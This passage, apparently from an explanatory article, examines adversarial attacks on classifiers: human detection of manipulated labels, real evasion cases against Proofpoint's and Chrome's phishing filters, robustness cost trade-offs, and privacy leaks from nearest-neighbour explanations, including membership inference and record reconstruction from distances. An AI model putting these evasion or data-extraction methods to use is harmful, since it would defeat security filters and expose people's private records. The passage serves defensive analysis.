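On ImageNet, people who saw neighbours were better at accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones, but only by four points over people who saw confidence alone. With roughly 300 answers in each group, that gain could be due to chance. All the neighbours came from the predicted class, so only their appearance could reveal an attack. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked.

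The loss of ten points on dogs is harder to explain by chance. The network's wrong label was often a breed that looked almost the same as the right one, so the neighbours made the label look correct. People caught more adversarial errors than ordinary ones on both collections, perhaps because many ordinary errors involve classes that are hard to tell apart. An attacker who chose a similar-looking label might therefore fool more people, but Nguyen and colleagues do not report testing this.

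An owner who tested the display only on natural pictures would have reached the opposite conclusion about dogs. People accepted 73.4% of the labels on natural test pictures when they saw neighbours, compared with 66.7% when they saw only the confidence. Most labels are right in ordinary use, so accepting more of them improves accuracy. Weighted for ordinary use, people with neighbours were right on 82.88% of dog pictures, more than with any other display and slightly more than the 81.14% from automatically accepting confident labels. Accepting labels more readily also made them easier to fool under attack.

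Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers. Those shown neighbours caught 47 of 64 adversarial errors (73%) and those shown heatmaps caught 32 of 46 (70%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Later work has mostly addressed other questions. *Position* (2025) notes that most research on adversarial examples assumes a fully autonomous system and counts an attack as successful if the prediction changes, regardless of what a human user would do next. *When AI Persuades* (2026) does study users, but manipulates the explanation of a wrong answer instead of the input.

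Phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, offer a more realistic test because people are their final target. Some pages that get past commercial detectors fool most people, including IT experts, while others are easy to recognise. Familiarity with the real website may not help. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), people who visited a brand's website more often were worse at detecting phishing, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence.

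### How attackers proceed in practice

Outside the laboratory, attackers seem to use much simpler methods. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) concludes from case studies and earlier reports that they mostly guess or follow rough rules of thumb. Several of the researchers work for technology and security companies.

One reason is that a classifier is only part of a larger system. Someone who posts spam on Facebook may not learn whether a classifier blocked the post, a person removed it or another filter caught it first. The response may also come late. An attacker in this position cannot run the step-by-step searches used in most experiments.

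Cost is another reason. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, not calculating an adversarial example. He saw no reason to prioritise adversarial examples, because simpler attacks already get past detectors.

Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence of adversarial examples against a company's phishing detector, one of their case studies. The website for *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 phishing pages that evaded detection. For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited a lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients.

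The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because classifier owners know only about the attacks they detect and have little reason to publish them. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that attacks on machine learning are less common than other security incidents, but suggests that companies monitor for them.

There is even less evidence about transparent classifiers. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and 89% of the papers tested only neural networks.

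### Two cases where attackers learned from the system

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) discuss evasion cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems. One case involved Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it checked. In 2019, researchers collected these scores, trained a copy of the filter on them, and used the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter let through.

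Google Chrome's phishing detector had a similar weakness. It runs inside the browser, so anyone can examine it. Researchers reverse-engineered an early version and found ways to disguise phishing pages. Google has since added a neural network that classifies images of pages.

In both cases, access to the system's workings helped the attackers, who were researchers. The Proofpoint attackers did not need a readable rule, since scores from an opaque model would have been enough to train a copy. There is no record in either case of a readable rule helping the defender find the cause. The clearest example of such help is still Satkiewicz's laboratory diagnosis of a digit classifier. Two cases are too few to establish whether readability helps attackers or defenders more.

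### When robustness is worth its cost

If attacks are rare, a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy may do more harm than good. Raff, Benaroch and Farris calculate the break-even point in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Let p be the share of inputs that come from attackers, A the ordinary model's accuracy, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If all errors are equally harmful, the two models are equally good when z = pA. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs from attackers, an owner should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

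This assumes that the robust model is as accurate under attack as on clean inputs, which is too generous. Suppose its accuracy under attack is R, and an adversarial error costs c times as much as an ordinary one. Robustness then pays if

c·p·R > (1 − p)·z.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has an R of about 0.75 and loses about six points of clean accuracy. If all errors were equally harmful, that loss would be justified only if attackers sent more than 7% of all inputs. If they sent one input in a thousand, an adversarial error would have to be about 80 times as harmful as an ordinary one to justify the loss.

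Raff and colleagues advise most companies to make cheaper changes to the surrounding system instead of building robust models. They accept, however, that a successful attack can cost much more than an ordinary error. For example, an honest borrower whose loan was approved by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. The loss from an attack could plausibly be 80 times as large in some such cases, but probably not in low-stakes tasks such as sorting holiday photographs.

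### Whether to publish the rule

Security researchers generally hold that a defence should still work when the attacker knows how it operates, and certificates meet this standard. Secrets leak, as the Proofpoint scores did, and secrecy keeps out independent experts who might find a flaw before an attacker does.

The practical argument for secrecy is that security measures work by making attacks harder. An attacker who does not know the rule has to submit trial inputs, which the owner can limit and may notice. If a lender publishes a seven-neighbour rule, its six-vote threshold and all the stored examples, a fraudster can test false applications without contacting the lender and submit only one that will pass.

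Owners have more reason to keep a classifier secret when fewer of its decisions are certified as safe from attack. The handwritten-digit prototypes of Voráček and Hein label 97.3% of digits correctly, and 73.0% are provably safe at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Publishing the classifier doesn't help an attacker with that budget on the safe digits. On another 24.3% of digits, the classifier is right but a successful attack exists, and secrecy might make it harder to find.

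A classifier's owner could publish the type of rule and the measured robustness, and give the thresholds and stored examples only to auditors. This would protect the thresholds better than full publication, but outsiders would have to trust the auditors.

### Neighbours are also people's records

Nearest-neighbour classifiers can also expose private data, because their explanations consist of training examples. If a lender explains a refusal by showing the seven most similar past applicants, it reveals their incomes and debts to the person it refused. Removing the names may not be enough if the other details identify someone.

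Even a list of distances can reveal private data. Someone who enters a colleague's details and gets a distance of zero has good reason to think the colleague once applied for a loan. Apruzzese and colleagues describe this type of attack, known as membership inference, as a general threat to machine learning. Exact distances can also reveal everything in a stored record. With ℓ2 distance and d features, the distances to the record from d + 1 suitably different inputs determine all its values, much as three distances fix a point on a map.

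Learned prototypes reduce the privacy problem because they need not match any one person, but image models that display patches of real training photographs as prototypes still have it. Learned prototypes also leave an auditor without case files to check, so for loans the best compromise may be to show past cases only to auditors and give applicants a counterfactual explanation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

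The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, along with known circumstances that could affect them. This information is for the organisation using the system, so Article 13 does not oblige a lender to disclose its thresholds to applicants.

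Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, the security measures must address "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", explicitly including adversarial examples. Neither article sets a minimum robust accuracy or requires a readable model. A black-box system could comply if its provider supplied suitable information and defences.

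The EU has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.
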